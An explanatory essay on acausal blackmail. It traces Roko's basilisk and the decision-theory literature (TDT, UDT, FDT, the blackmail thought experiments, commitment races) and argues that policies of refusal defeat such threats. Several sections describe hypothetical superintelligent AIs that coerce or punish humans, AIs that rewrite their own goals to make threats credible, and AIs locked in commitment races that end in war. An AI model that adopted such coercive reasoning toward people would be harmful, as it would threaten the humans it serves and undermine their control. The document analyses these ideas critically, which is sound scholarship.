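# Acausal blackmail: threats from agents one never meets, from Roko's basilisk to today

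## Roko's argument of July 2010 and the decision theory behind it

Acausal blackmail, which some writers call acausal extortion, is a threat that is supposed to work through mutual prediction alone, with no message or other causal contact between the threatener and the target. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. It became widely known through a July 2010 post on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the post, a user called Roko suggested that a future, well-meaning superintelligent AI might punish people who had known it could exist and had not done everything they could to bring it about. The argument later became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because on Roko's reasoning merely hearing the argument put a person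 at risk. Most people who discussed it on LessWrong rejected it, and nobody has shown how such a threat could work on a human being.

In an ordinary threat, each step causes the next. A woman tells her neighbour that she will beat him up if he steals from her, he decides whether to steal, and she finds out what he did and either carries out the threat or drops it. In acausal blackmail, she never tells him. He has to work out for himself what she would do, and she has to choose how to act by considering what he will have worked out. In acausal trade, the friendly version, two agents without contact each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Acausal blackmail and acausal trade both depend on the claim that a prediction can replace a message, and that claim came out of an older puzzle about cooperation.

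### Two decisions linked without a cause between them

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the puzzle in *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper on a later theory related to those Roko used. An agent and her perfect psychological twin are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in exactly the same way.

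Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, and a CDT agent defects here. Let *p* be the probability that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000*p* dollars on average, and defecting is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, and nothing she does in her room can change what happens in the other one. Her twin reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each, though they would have gotten $1,000,000 each if both had cooperated.

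The calculation treats *p* as a fixed number unrelated to her own choice, although she knows that her twin will choose as she does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses that knowledge. It is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things stand. If the twin's choice matches hers with probability *q*, cooperating brings 1,000,000*q* on average and defecting brings 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so cooperating is better whenever *q* is above 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. But EDT agents also respond to correlations that give them no control over anything. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent still gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion.

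Yudkowsky wanted a theory that cooperates with the twin and ignores the lesion, so he proposed timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. His 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* illustrates the link with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows what the Venusian one shows, because both depend on the same arithmetic, even though neither calculator acts on the other. The twins' decisions depend on shared reasoning in the same way, so a TDT agent asks how that reasoning should come out, sees that "both cooperate" beats "both defect", and cooperates. A lesion does no reasoning about the smoker, so the smoker's decision does not settle whether the lesion is present. Yudkowsky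 (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, added that followers of CDT and EDT would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could.

The cryptographer Wei Dai proposed a rival in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009 according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai pictured the agent as a computer program that has to return some output, and asked what would follow from its returning one output instead of another. The consequences include what happens everywhere that program runs, and everywhere a different program runs that logically must give the same result. This proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*,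 a UDT agent acts as though it had already made all the commitments it would have wished to make. This helps with cooperation, and it also matters a good deal for threats.

### Alice and Bob

The twins decide at the same time, but the reasoning does not require this. LessWrong's reference page on the basilisk describes two agents who live at different times, in a case that looks like blackmail. Alice lives before Bob, who is a program. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will one day exist, so she can predict how he will respond to either choice. If she dreads the bad treatment more than she would miss the money, she pays. Bob has not sent her a threat, and could not have, but her knowledge of his program has the same effect.

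Only Bob needs an exotic decision theory. Alice's money reaches him in the ordinary way, and given his program, leaving it for him causes him to treat her well, so a CDT agent in her position would pay too.

Suppose Bob follows CDT. By the time he runs, Alice has either paid or not, and hurting her would use up resources without changing that, so he would not bother. Alice sees this in his code and keeps her money. If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he can reason that Alice, in modelling him accurately, had something like a copy of his program in her head, so his choice and her earlier prediction of it are outputs of one computation. If Alice pays only when she predicts that Bob would punish her for refusing, punishing begins to look like the better output. This is clearest in UDT, which evaluates Bob's policy from a standpoint before he learns what Alice did. Even so, Bob only seems able to blackmail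 her. According to LessWrong's page, nobody has formally demonstrated that agents of this kind give in to blackmail, or in what circumstances they would.

This worry was older than Roko's post. Yudkowsky had described a model of blackmail at a workshop on decision theory, and Stuart Armstrong wrote it up on LessWrong in March 2010. Armstrong's follow-up, *Blackmail, nukes and the prisoner's dilemma*, shows how small the step is from cooperation to coercion. A baron and a countess play a game in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The baron can choose a rule for responding to the countess's move, and she must take his rule as given. His best rule is to copy her. She then cooperates, and both get 3, whereas two CDT players would each have got 1.

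Armstrong then gives each player a nuclear bomb that would destroy them both. The baron now does better with a different rule, which is to defect if the countess cooperates and set off the bomb if she does anything else. She cooperates, since every alternative is worse, and gets nothing, while he gets 5. His reasoning is the same in both games, and the only difference is that he now has a sufficiently terrible option to attach to his rule. His advantage comes entirely from the stipulation that only she has to adapt to the other player.

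### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko put a non-malicious superintelligence in Bob's place and the readers of LessWrong in Alice's. The AI's goal was to be humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), meaning what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had proposed CEV as the goal for a superintelligent AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would work out what an idealised version of people would wish for, repeat this for humanity as a whole, and look for the desires that converge.

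Roko's post of 23 July 2010 was titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It followed a post from the previous day about how much committed donors could be expected to give up to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Yudkowsky soon deleted the 23 July post, but RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, preserves long extracts in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

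The argument assumes that the AI has good intentions. People die every day that it does not exist, and it could have saved many of them, so it has reason to want to have been created earlier. More money for reducing existential risk might have made that happen. If the AI also reasons acausally, it can judge a policy partly by how people would have acted because they predicted it. So, Roko wrote, it might have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than 100% of their disposable incomes. (To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an action one may later have reason not to take.) Someone who expected this punishment would give more.

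People who had never thought about existential risk would have nothing to fear, because a threat they could not foresee could not have moved them. Those in danger would be the people already trying to help, or as Roko put it, perhaps "the least generous half" of them. The most exposed would be those who had considered this very argument. Roko reasoned, as in the case of Alice, that the threat works through the target's model of the threatener, and a person who has thought about the AI's reasoning is more likely to have such a model. Giving more out of fear would be no protection, since the incentive works on exactly the kind of person who thinks that way. Roko called all this "unjust" but also very utilitarian, since a small number of people would suffer for the sake of a much larger number.

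The post offered individual donors a way out, which explains its title. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. Roko proposed buying a ticket with a firm commitment to give away any winnings, and counting that as keeping one's side of the bargain.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Rob Bensinger's 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* cites an exchange from the original thread to show this. A commenter had objected that threats of torture would lead a mob to storm the institute that hoped to build the AI, and would bring in no extra donations. Roko agreed and said he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He wanted the designers to replace CEV with a goal that could not use "negative incentives on x-risk reducers".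 The argument is a reduction to absurdity: an AI built to follow humanity's extrapolated wishes may torture its own supporters, which is intolerable, so we should build something else. Many later accounts misread it as an appeal for donations.

### The direct replies

Roko's argument depended on many assumptions all being true, and critics disputed different ones. Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in a 2014 Reddit discussion.

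One reply to Roko is that an AI that faithfully pursued what humanity would want on reflection would not use torture or blackmail, because both are contrary to ordinary human values. Yudkowsky thought this too obvious to need arguing and called the part about CEV "just a red herring". The reply seems to me mostly right about Roko's own scenario, though it is not a proof. Nobody has computed what CEV would recommend, and Roko suggested that it might be more coldly utilitarian than its supporters expected. But for him to be right, humanity's idealised wishes would have to converge on torturing well-meaning donors, and he gave no reason to expect that beyond the arithmetic of lives saved. The reply does not cover AIs with other goals, which might be willing to use torture or blackmail, and Yudkowsky said that he had been concerned about the whole class of similar scenarios, never the version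 about CEV.

In 2010, commenters on LessWrong raised an objection that applies to any threatener, kind or cruel. Once the AI exists, punishing people who failed to help create it would use resources and gain nothing, because the punishment cannot change what they did years earlier. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, and it is decisive under causal decision theory (CDT).

He also pointed out that it is weaker than it looks. The claim that follow-through is pointless after the fact closely resembles the claim that cooperating with one's twin is pointless when one cannot affect her choice. As Yudkowsky observed, anyone who rejects the second claim has implicitly challenged the first. The woman with the thieving neighbour shows why. Standard game theory grants that he would not steal from a woman who was sure to retaliate, but it rules her retaliation out as irrational, since after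 the theft it only adds to her losses. Under UDT, as LessWrong explains, it can be rational for her to be the sort of person who retaliates, provided that such people seldom suffer thefts and so seldom have to retaliate.

A little algebra makes the condition exact. Let *a* be the share of informed people who help if the AI's policy is to punish those who do not, and *b* the share who help if it has no such policy. Let *G* be what each helper is worth to the AI, and *K* the cost of each punishment, which for a benevolent AI includes the suffering itself. Judged in advance, the policy pays only if

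(*a* − *b*)*G* > (1 − *a*)*K*.

A CDT agent deciding after the fact sets the left side to zero, because everyone has already helped or not, so it never punishes. A UDT agent keeps the left side in the calculation, which answers the simplest objection to the threat, but only if *a* is larger than *b*. If the commenter was right about the mob with pitchforks, *a* is smaller and the policy defeats its own purpose.

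The threatener faces a further difficulty, even if the AI uses an acausal decision theory. The AI would most like people to believe in the punishment without ever having to punish anyone. Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best if the other cooperates in the expectation of being matched, and the player then defects. Here "defecting" means leaving everyone alone. The quantity *a* − *b* measures how far people's behaviour depends on what the AI would *actually do*, not how frightened they are. If they would be equally frightened of an AI that was bluffing, *a* equals *b*, and carrying out the punishment would only waste resources.

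Alice could not be fooled like this, because she had Bob's code in front of her. Yudkowsky denied that any human being is in Alice's position. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge needed to become a target, even if they were trying to become one. Under TDT, two players need strong knowledge of each other before they can cooperate with confidence, even when both want to succeed. A blackmailer's target has every reason not to acquire that knowledge.

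The most damaging reply to Roko's claim about who is exposed is that reading his argument doesn't give a person a working model of a particular AI. The reader learns that some AI might punish people, but this no more lets them model a particular AI than having heard of chess engines lets them predict a particular engine's next move.

An objection is that prediction does not always require a copy of the source code. People often predict one another's behaviour from general considerations, and perhaps one can predict in the same way that a utilitarian AI would see the advantage in punishing. The theory did not settle how much such reasoning counts. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky listed among the gaps in TDT its treatment of computations that reason abstractly about others without simulating them exactly. Still, such a prediction has to favour one answer before it can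 link two decisions, and here the considerations include the AI's excellent reasons to bluff. A person who weighs them all cannot reliably predict that the AI would follow through, which the threat required.

Yudkowsky said that the basilisk did not work so far as he knew, but he did not claim to have proved it. He said there were other obstacles, which he preferred not to discuss in case someone found a way around the ones he had named. The obstacle of knowledge also depends on human limitations, and would not protect two AI systems that could read each other's programs. Whether a threat works between such agents depends on an assumption made in the cases of Alice and the countess, that the threatener's policy is settled and the target adapts to it. The target might instead have a settled policy of refusing, and the threatener would have to adapt to that. In a comment under his 2009 post,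 Yudkowsky had already called the question of "who acts first" in such timeless negotiations an open problem.

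## The case for a policy of refusal, 2010 to 2017

Yudkowsky had already suggested an answer in July 2010, in an angry comment under Roko's post that is preserved on LessWrong. He wrote that there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which one takes part in all beneficial acausal trades and ignores "all attempts at acausal blackmail". In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing strategy alone. If targets ignore all blackmail, nobody gains by threatening them, and if nobody threatens them, they have no reason to start giving in. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet prove this and that a proof would need a better worked-out version of TDT. As a backstop, he proposed that a well-designed superintelligent AI could cancel out whatever people had done under acausal blackmail, so that a blackmailer would gain nothing even from a target who gave in.

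In the opposite equilibrium, the victim pays. *The Blackmail Equation*, Armstrong's March 2010 write-up of Yudkowsky's workshop model, describes a baron and a countess who have had an affair. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. If she pays for his silence, she loses 10 and he gains 10. The baron considers each rule he might adopt and works out what she would do if she took that rule as fixed. Under the rule "silence if you pay, exposure if you don't", she pays, since losing 10 is better than losing 100. He never has to reveal the affair, so the size of his own loss from exposure doesn't matter.

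If the countess's rule is fixed instead, and she will never pay, the baron loses 100 by exposing her and nothing by staying silent, so he keeps quiet. The payoffs are the same as before, but now the baron has to adapt instead of the countess. A commenter asked what was to stop the countess from having precommitted never to respond to blackmail. One reply was that whoever precommits first wins. Another was that "first" is meaningless here, because an agent's source code already determines what it will do in every situation. The later theory followed the second reply.

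### The virus and the stolen source code

Soares and Fallenstein worked the idea out in detail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, released their report on 16 December 2014 (MIRI, *New report*, 2014), and a 2015 conference accepted a shorter version. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger later recommended the report to readers who wanted to understand the decision theory.

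In the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, an AI agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can perfectly predict the agent's actions from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. The researcher will release it only when quite sure that the agent will pay.

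Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays, because paying loses it $100 million and refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the agent would refuse, the researcher foresees that too and doesn't release it. So although the CDT agent makes what looks like the better choice at every point, it ends up $100 million poorer than an agent that would refuse.

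The remedy is policy selection, in which the agent compares whole policies, picks the one with the best results, and then takes the action that policy prescribes for what it has observed. A policy of paying if the virus is out brings on the virus and costs $100 million, while a policy of refusing costs nothing. The $150 million loss that leads the CDT agent to pay does not occur under either policy. The philosopher David Gauthier had advocated choosing by overall policy in 1994, as Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge.

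Soares and Fallenstein defend ignoring the virus even after it has been released, though this may seem perverse. They argue that the agent is in a sense acting as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only the researcher's prediction of an agent seeing it. It has to respond the same way in both cases, and its response in the prediction determines whether there will be a virus.

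A CDT agent would agree with this if asked early enough. Before the researcher gets hold of its code, it would gladly pay to bind itself to refuse, because this would cause the researcher to make a different prediction. So precommitment can protect even a CDT agent, but only if it foresees the threat while it can still influence the prediction.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original source code when the agent gets a free chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. The researcher takes this chance into account but works only from the original code, so the agent can no longer do anything to cause a different prediction. The agent's losses, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

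| | Researcher predicts that the agent will bind itself | Researcher predicts that it will not |
|---|---|---|
| Agent binds itself to refuse | 0 | 150 |
| Agent does not bind itself | 0 | 100 |

A CDT agent takes the prediction as fixed and compares the two entries in each column. Both choices cost nothing if the researcher expects the agent to bind itself, but staying unbound saves $50 million if the researcher doesn't. So the agent declines the offer, even though the offer is free. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent certain of facing the blackmail would pay up to $49 million to avoid the modification.

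But the researcher predicts perfectly, so the agent loses nothing if it binds itself and $100 million if it doesn't. Binding itself is clearly better. Like the CDT twin in the prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agent goes wrong by giving weight to outcomes that cannot happen.

Policy selection alone does not fix this. An agent that compares whole policies but judges each one only by its causal effects would still pay, because a policy of refusing has no causal effect on a prediction made from old code. The agent also needs to treat the prediction and its own choice as one computation, so that when it considers refusing, it considers a world in which the researcher's model of it refuses too. UDT combines policy selection with this way of treating predictions.

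Soares and Fallenstein give a version of UDT simple enough to follow by hand. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst, here 0, −100 and −150, and looks for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to the best one. No proof shows that paying leads to 0, since an agent that pays gets the virus, but one does show that refusing leads to 0, since the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too. The search ends with that proof, and the agent refuses.

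This proved refusal in one case, which is much less than the equilibrium Yudkowsky had asserted. The algorithm also only defines a good choice, because running it would require a way to tell whether any given proof exists, which no computer can do in general. More seriously, the same algorithm sometimes gives in. In a game Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011, a human and a UDT agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human remembers only that UDT is a very powerful predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

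Slepnev's human makes no threat, but has already settled on a choice, and the agent adapts to it as the countess adapted to the baron. In Retro Blackmail the researcher adapts to the agent, because Soares and Fallenstein stipulate that the researcher will not act without a favourable prediction. A better decision theory lets the agent take advantage of a researcher who behaves this way, but cannot make the researcher do so.

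### A thousand dollars against a million

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares recast these ideas as functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent picks the best output of the mathematical function that its decision computes. They argued that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. An FDT agent, like a UDT agent, gets the benefit of precommitting without the foresight, and sometimes the resources, that an actual precommitment takes.

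This applies to promises as well as threats, and two of their cases show the difference using the same sums. In one, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left there would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. A CDT agent would see no reason to pay once he was safe, so he cannot honestly promise to, and she leaves him behind. An FDT agent would pay, so he can honestly promise to, and she takes him to the city.

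In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She does not want to incriminate herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that he will pay. She therefore sends her letter to CDT and EDT agents, who would pay on receiving it, but not to an FDT agent, who would refuse.

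The driver and the blackmailer both choose people they expect to pay, but the driver rescues them and the blackmailer threatens them. An FDT agent therefore pays the driver and refuses the blackmailer, although each wants $1,000 and $1 million is at stake in both cases. The agent does not need a definition of blackmail to tell them apart. At least in cases as clear as these, comparing policies is enough to make it accept good trades and ignore threats, as Yudkowsky had described in 2010.

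The blackmailer has so far been infallible. Let *e* be the probability that she mistakes a refuser for a payer and runs the program anyway. A target whose policy is to pay always gets the letter and always loses $1,000. One whose policy is to refuse loses $1,000,000 with probability *e*. Refusing is therefore better on average when

*e* × 1,000,000 < 1,000, which means *e* < 0.001, or 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an FDT agent refuses to pay when the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. The agent refuses even after receiving the letter, when he knows that the blackmailer has misjudged him and that he will now lose the full $1 million. They accept this consequence because, they argue, it is better to be the kind of agent who refuses.

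They then write that he would pay if the error rate were "0.011%", but they must have meant 0.11%. At 0.011%, refusing costs 0.00011 × $1,000,000 = $110 on average, which is less than $1,000, so he would refuse. At 0.11%, the expected loss is 0.0011 × $1,000,000 = $1,100, so he would pay. The slip does not affect the argument.

The threshold is the demand divided by the damage. In Counterfactual Blackmail it would be 100/150, so refusing would remain the better policy even if the researcher wrongly released the virus against refusers 60% of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail, slightly more than one mistake in a thousand is enough to make paying better. The argument for refusal is therefore most fragile when the demand is small and the threatened damage is large. However, the calculation requires that the threatener, the demand and the error rate are known, and that the threatener carries out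 the threat. Nobody knows any of this about the AI that Roko imagined, so the calculation gives no reason to comply with it.

### Paying for good news

EDT agents can also lose money to someone who is not threatening them. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and writes to her only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter reasons that if she pays, the house has no termites, and if she refuses, it has them. She would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites, which was already settled before the predictor wrote to her.

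The 2014 version of the case, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, shows how much this habit costs. A trading agent has a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million, and a researcher sends a letter on the same terms, asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, so it loses 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million on average. An agent that would refuse is no more likely to have a scandal, and loses 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million on average.

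Despite its name, XOR Blackmail involves no threat. The predictor neither brings the termites nor offers to remove them, and it has nothing to carry out if the homeowner refuses. CDT and FDT agents both keep their money. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the philosopher David Lewis that EDT recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news", though they think his example fails to show this. This matters for acausal blackmail because a target might comply with a distant agent merely because complying would be a good sign. Unless her compliance also settles what that agent does, it would be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about.

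### When no letter arrives

In all these cases the agent learns something before it chooses, by seeing the virus or reading the letter. In acausal blackmail nobody sends a letter, so the target never has to stand firm against a program that is already running, which was FDT's hardest recommendation. The lesson of Retro Blackmail still applies. If the threatener's prediction and the target's choice really are one computation, then the target's refusal determines that an accurate threatener will have predicted it.

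A policy of punishment could benefit Roko's AI only if *a*, the share of informed people who help under the threat, was larger than *b*, the share who help without it. People with a policy of refusal behave the same with or without the threat. If everyone has such a policy, *a* equals *b*, so the threatener gains nothing and still has to use resources to punish people. This is true even if the threatener uses UDT, although such a threatener could answer the objection that punishment is pointless after the fact.

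It depends on three assumptions about the threatener:

- It predicts well. Otherwise it will harm some refusers by mistake, and if it does so often enough, paying becomes the cheaper policy.
- It threatens only those it expects to comply. If it punished everyone who failed to comply, whatever it had predicted about them, a policy of refusal would give no protection.
- It loses by follow-through, as the mechanical blackmailer loses a million dollars if her program publishes. If punishing people cost it nothing, it would have no reason to spare those it expected to refuse.

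The assumption about whom a threatener targets is the easiest to dispute, because threateners can choose policies too. LessWrong notes that an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a costly threat. It recommends a credible commitment never to give in, but concedes that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. A threatener might commit to punishing refusers in the hope that targets would adapt, and critics of the refusal argument later discussed the "commitment races" that could result.

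FDT did not close this gap, because Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for working out which things in the world depend on an agent's decision function. They called this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. In Mechanical Blackmail they could stipulate that the blackmailer's prediction depends on the agent's decision function, but a person wondering about a distant agent that has never contacted her would first have to find out whether it is predicting her at all.

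## Objections to the refusal argument, and replies, 2018 to 2026

### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Yudkowsky and Soares judged refusal by how well refusers do overall. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who had refereed their paper for a journal, objected that this doesn't help someone who is already being blackmailed. Suppose a secret would ruin you if revealed, and a blackmailer will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well, though not perfectly. You know you will never face anything similar again, so refusing cannot build a reputation. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

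If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing the $1 demand only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, which is the demand divided by the damage. Below that rate the two sides disagree, and Schwarz admitted that neither could prove its verdict from neutral premises. The claim that FDT agents do better doesn't settle the dispute, because it holds only if one also counts how rarely they are threatened. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better.

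MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, described a case in which the same reasoning gets you killed. You must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100 and taking Left is free, but a long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected you to take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and you can see the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict you again.

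FDT recommends Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore better on average unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill finds it bizarre to follow that calculation when one can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one. Refusing a blackmailer who is certain to follow through also violates this principle.

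Defenders of FDT replied that the case depends on the predictor's tiny failure rate, which we are asked to ignore. If the predictor were perfect, nobody who would take Left on seeing a bomb could see one there. Once the failure rate is part of the problem, they think we should judge a choice by its expected value before the prediction. One defender applied this to a blackmailer who can misjudge payers as well as refusers. If exposure is nine times as bad as paying, refusing is better whenever her predictions are right more than 90% of the time.

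Heighn, a LessWrong user on the defenders' side, asked critics which decision theory they would want to run if they knew they might meet a blackmailer. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that this is the wrong question. It argues that nobody disputes that some dispositions do better on average, but that a decision theory should tell people which act is rational in their situation.

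By this stage the two sides agreed about nearly everything except the word "rational". A later proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum was to call FDT "commitment theory" instead of a decision theory, since it studies what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. FDT's recommendations would stay the same, and causal decision theorists could keep "rational" for the best act now available. Under the proposal, people would make a single general commitment to do whatever they would have wanted to precommit to, though it leaves open whether a real person could keep that commitment when faced with the bomb. The proposal describes the disagreement well, but it gives someone who never made the commitment, and doesn't want to make it now, no reason to refuse blackmail.

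The objection is much weaker when no letter arrives, because even a committed causal decision theorist then faces no definite ruin that paying a dollar would prevent.

Another of MacAskill's objections bears more directly on acausal threats. A predictor need not run anything like your reasoning. If Scots tend to choose one way and the English the other, she could just check where you come from. FDT would then treat the match between her prediction and your choice as a mere correlation and ignore it, as CDT does. By the same logic, FDT agents, too, would pay a blackmailer who picked her victims by nationality, since their reasoning wouldn't affect whom she picked.

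MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. Whether it does the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means to its users. If he is right, the refusal argument is weaker, because it treats the target's choice and the threatener's prediction as one computation. Acausal blackmail relies on the same link, so the objection weakens the threat as much as the defence.

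Schwarz also thought that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. If a man is so proud that he would rather be ruined along with his blackmailer than pay her, refusing is rational under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagined an AI that gives itself this kind of pride by rewriting its goals so that giving in to blackmail becomes enormously bad by its own standards. It then convinces potential blackmailers that it has done so. This makes sense only if the AI expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe. A distant agent couldn't observe those goals, so it would have to predict the change.

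Threateners can use the same method. Miller and colleagues explain that an AI whose threats are not credible would gain by visibly giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, because it would then want to carry out its threats.

### Commitment races

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo described what happens when both sides try to bind themselves, which he called a commitment race. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws out the steering wheel wins if the other driver sees this and can still steer. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash.

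Kokotajlo argued that any agents who choose purely by expected consequences are under pressure to bind themselves before they learn what the others have done, because they give in to commitments they know about and exploit others who would give in. What counts as "before" depends on which commitments an agent has worked out by the time it makes its own, not on clock time. Since agents can learn about each other by reasoning, two that never meet could still race to commit first.

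The race to commit first undermines the assumption that a threatener will spare those it expects to refuse. A threatener in such a race would bind itself to punish refusers before working out whether its targets will refuse, and if they do, both sides lose. Disaster can also happen without ill will. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, they end up at war.

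A commenter objected that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it, and the other side can avoid finding out. A driver in a game of Chicken can put on a blindfold, and an agent can decline to model another agent. Kokotajlo replied that the other driver can still see the blindfold, so wearing it is another commitment. Declining to model the threatener may still be enough to protect the target of an acausal threat, because a threat she has never modelled cannot influence her, and a threatener that predicts her well knows this.

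Yudkowsky replied that sensible agents would not give way to a commitment merely because someone had made it. His example was the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, with both getting nothing after a rejection. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for the fair amount. Committing to the demand beforehand doesn't help, because the responder accepts with the same probability either way.

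Under the same rule, the responder accepts a larger demand of *d* dollars with a probability just under 5/*d*. The figures below use the limiting case, exactly 5/*d*.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Expected waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
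| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Randomly refusing some unfair demands costs the responder money. She could accept a demand for $6 and get $4 for certain, but instead she expects about $3.33, because about one time in six she refuses and both players get nothing. She still does better than if she rejected every unfair demand, which would leave her with nothing, and her policy removes the proposer's reason to ask for more than $5.

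Mikhail Samin later extended the method to threats. In his version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as fair. Against a driver who has committed to going straight, Samin would swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 from the coin toss. The other driver expects to lose 3.97, compared with 1 for always swerving and 100 for never swerving.

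The same sum works for blackmail. Let *G* be what the threatener gains if the target complies, *K* what follow-through costs the threatener, and *q* the probability that the target complies. Making the threat is worth *qG* − (1 − *q*)*K*, which is negative when

*q* < *K*/(*G* + *K*).

In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if she carries out the threat. Even if the target paid 99.9% of the time, she would lose money on average by threatening him. If carrying out the threat cost her only $10, he would have to refuse about 99% of the time to deter her. If it cost her nothing, any chance that he would pay would make the threat profitable on average. Samin advises targets who know nothing about the threatener's payoffs not to give in, and anyone worrying about a hypothetical future AI is in that situation.

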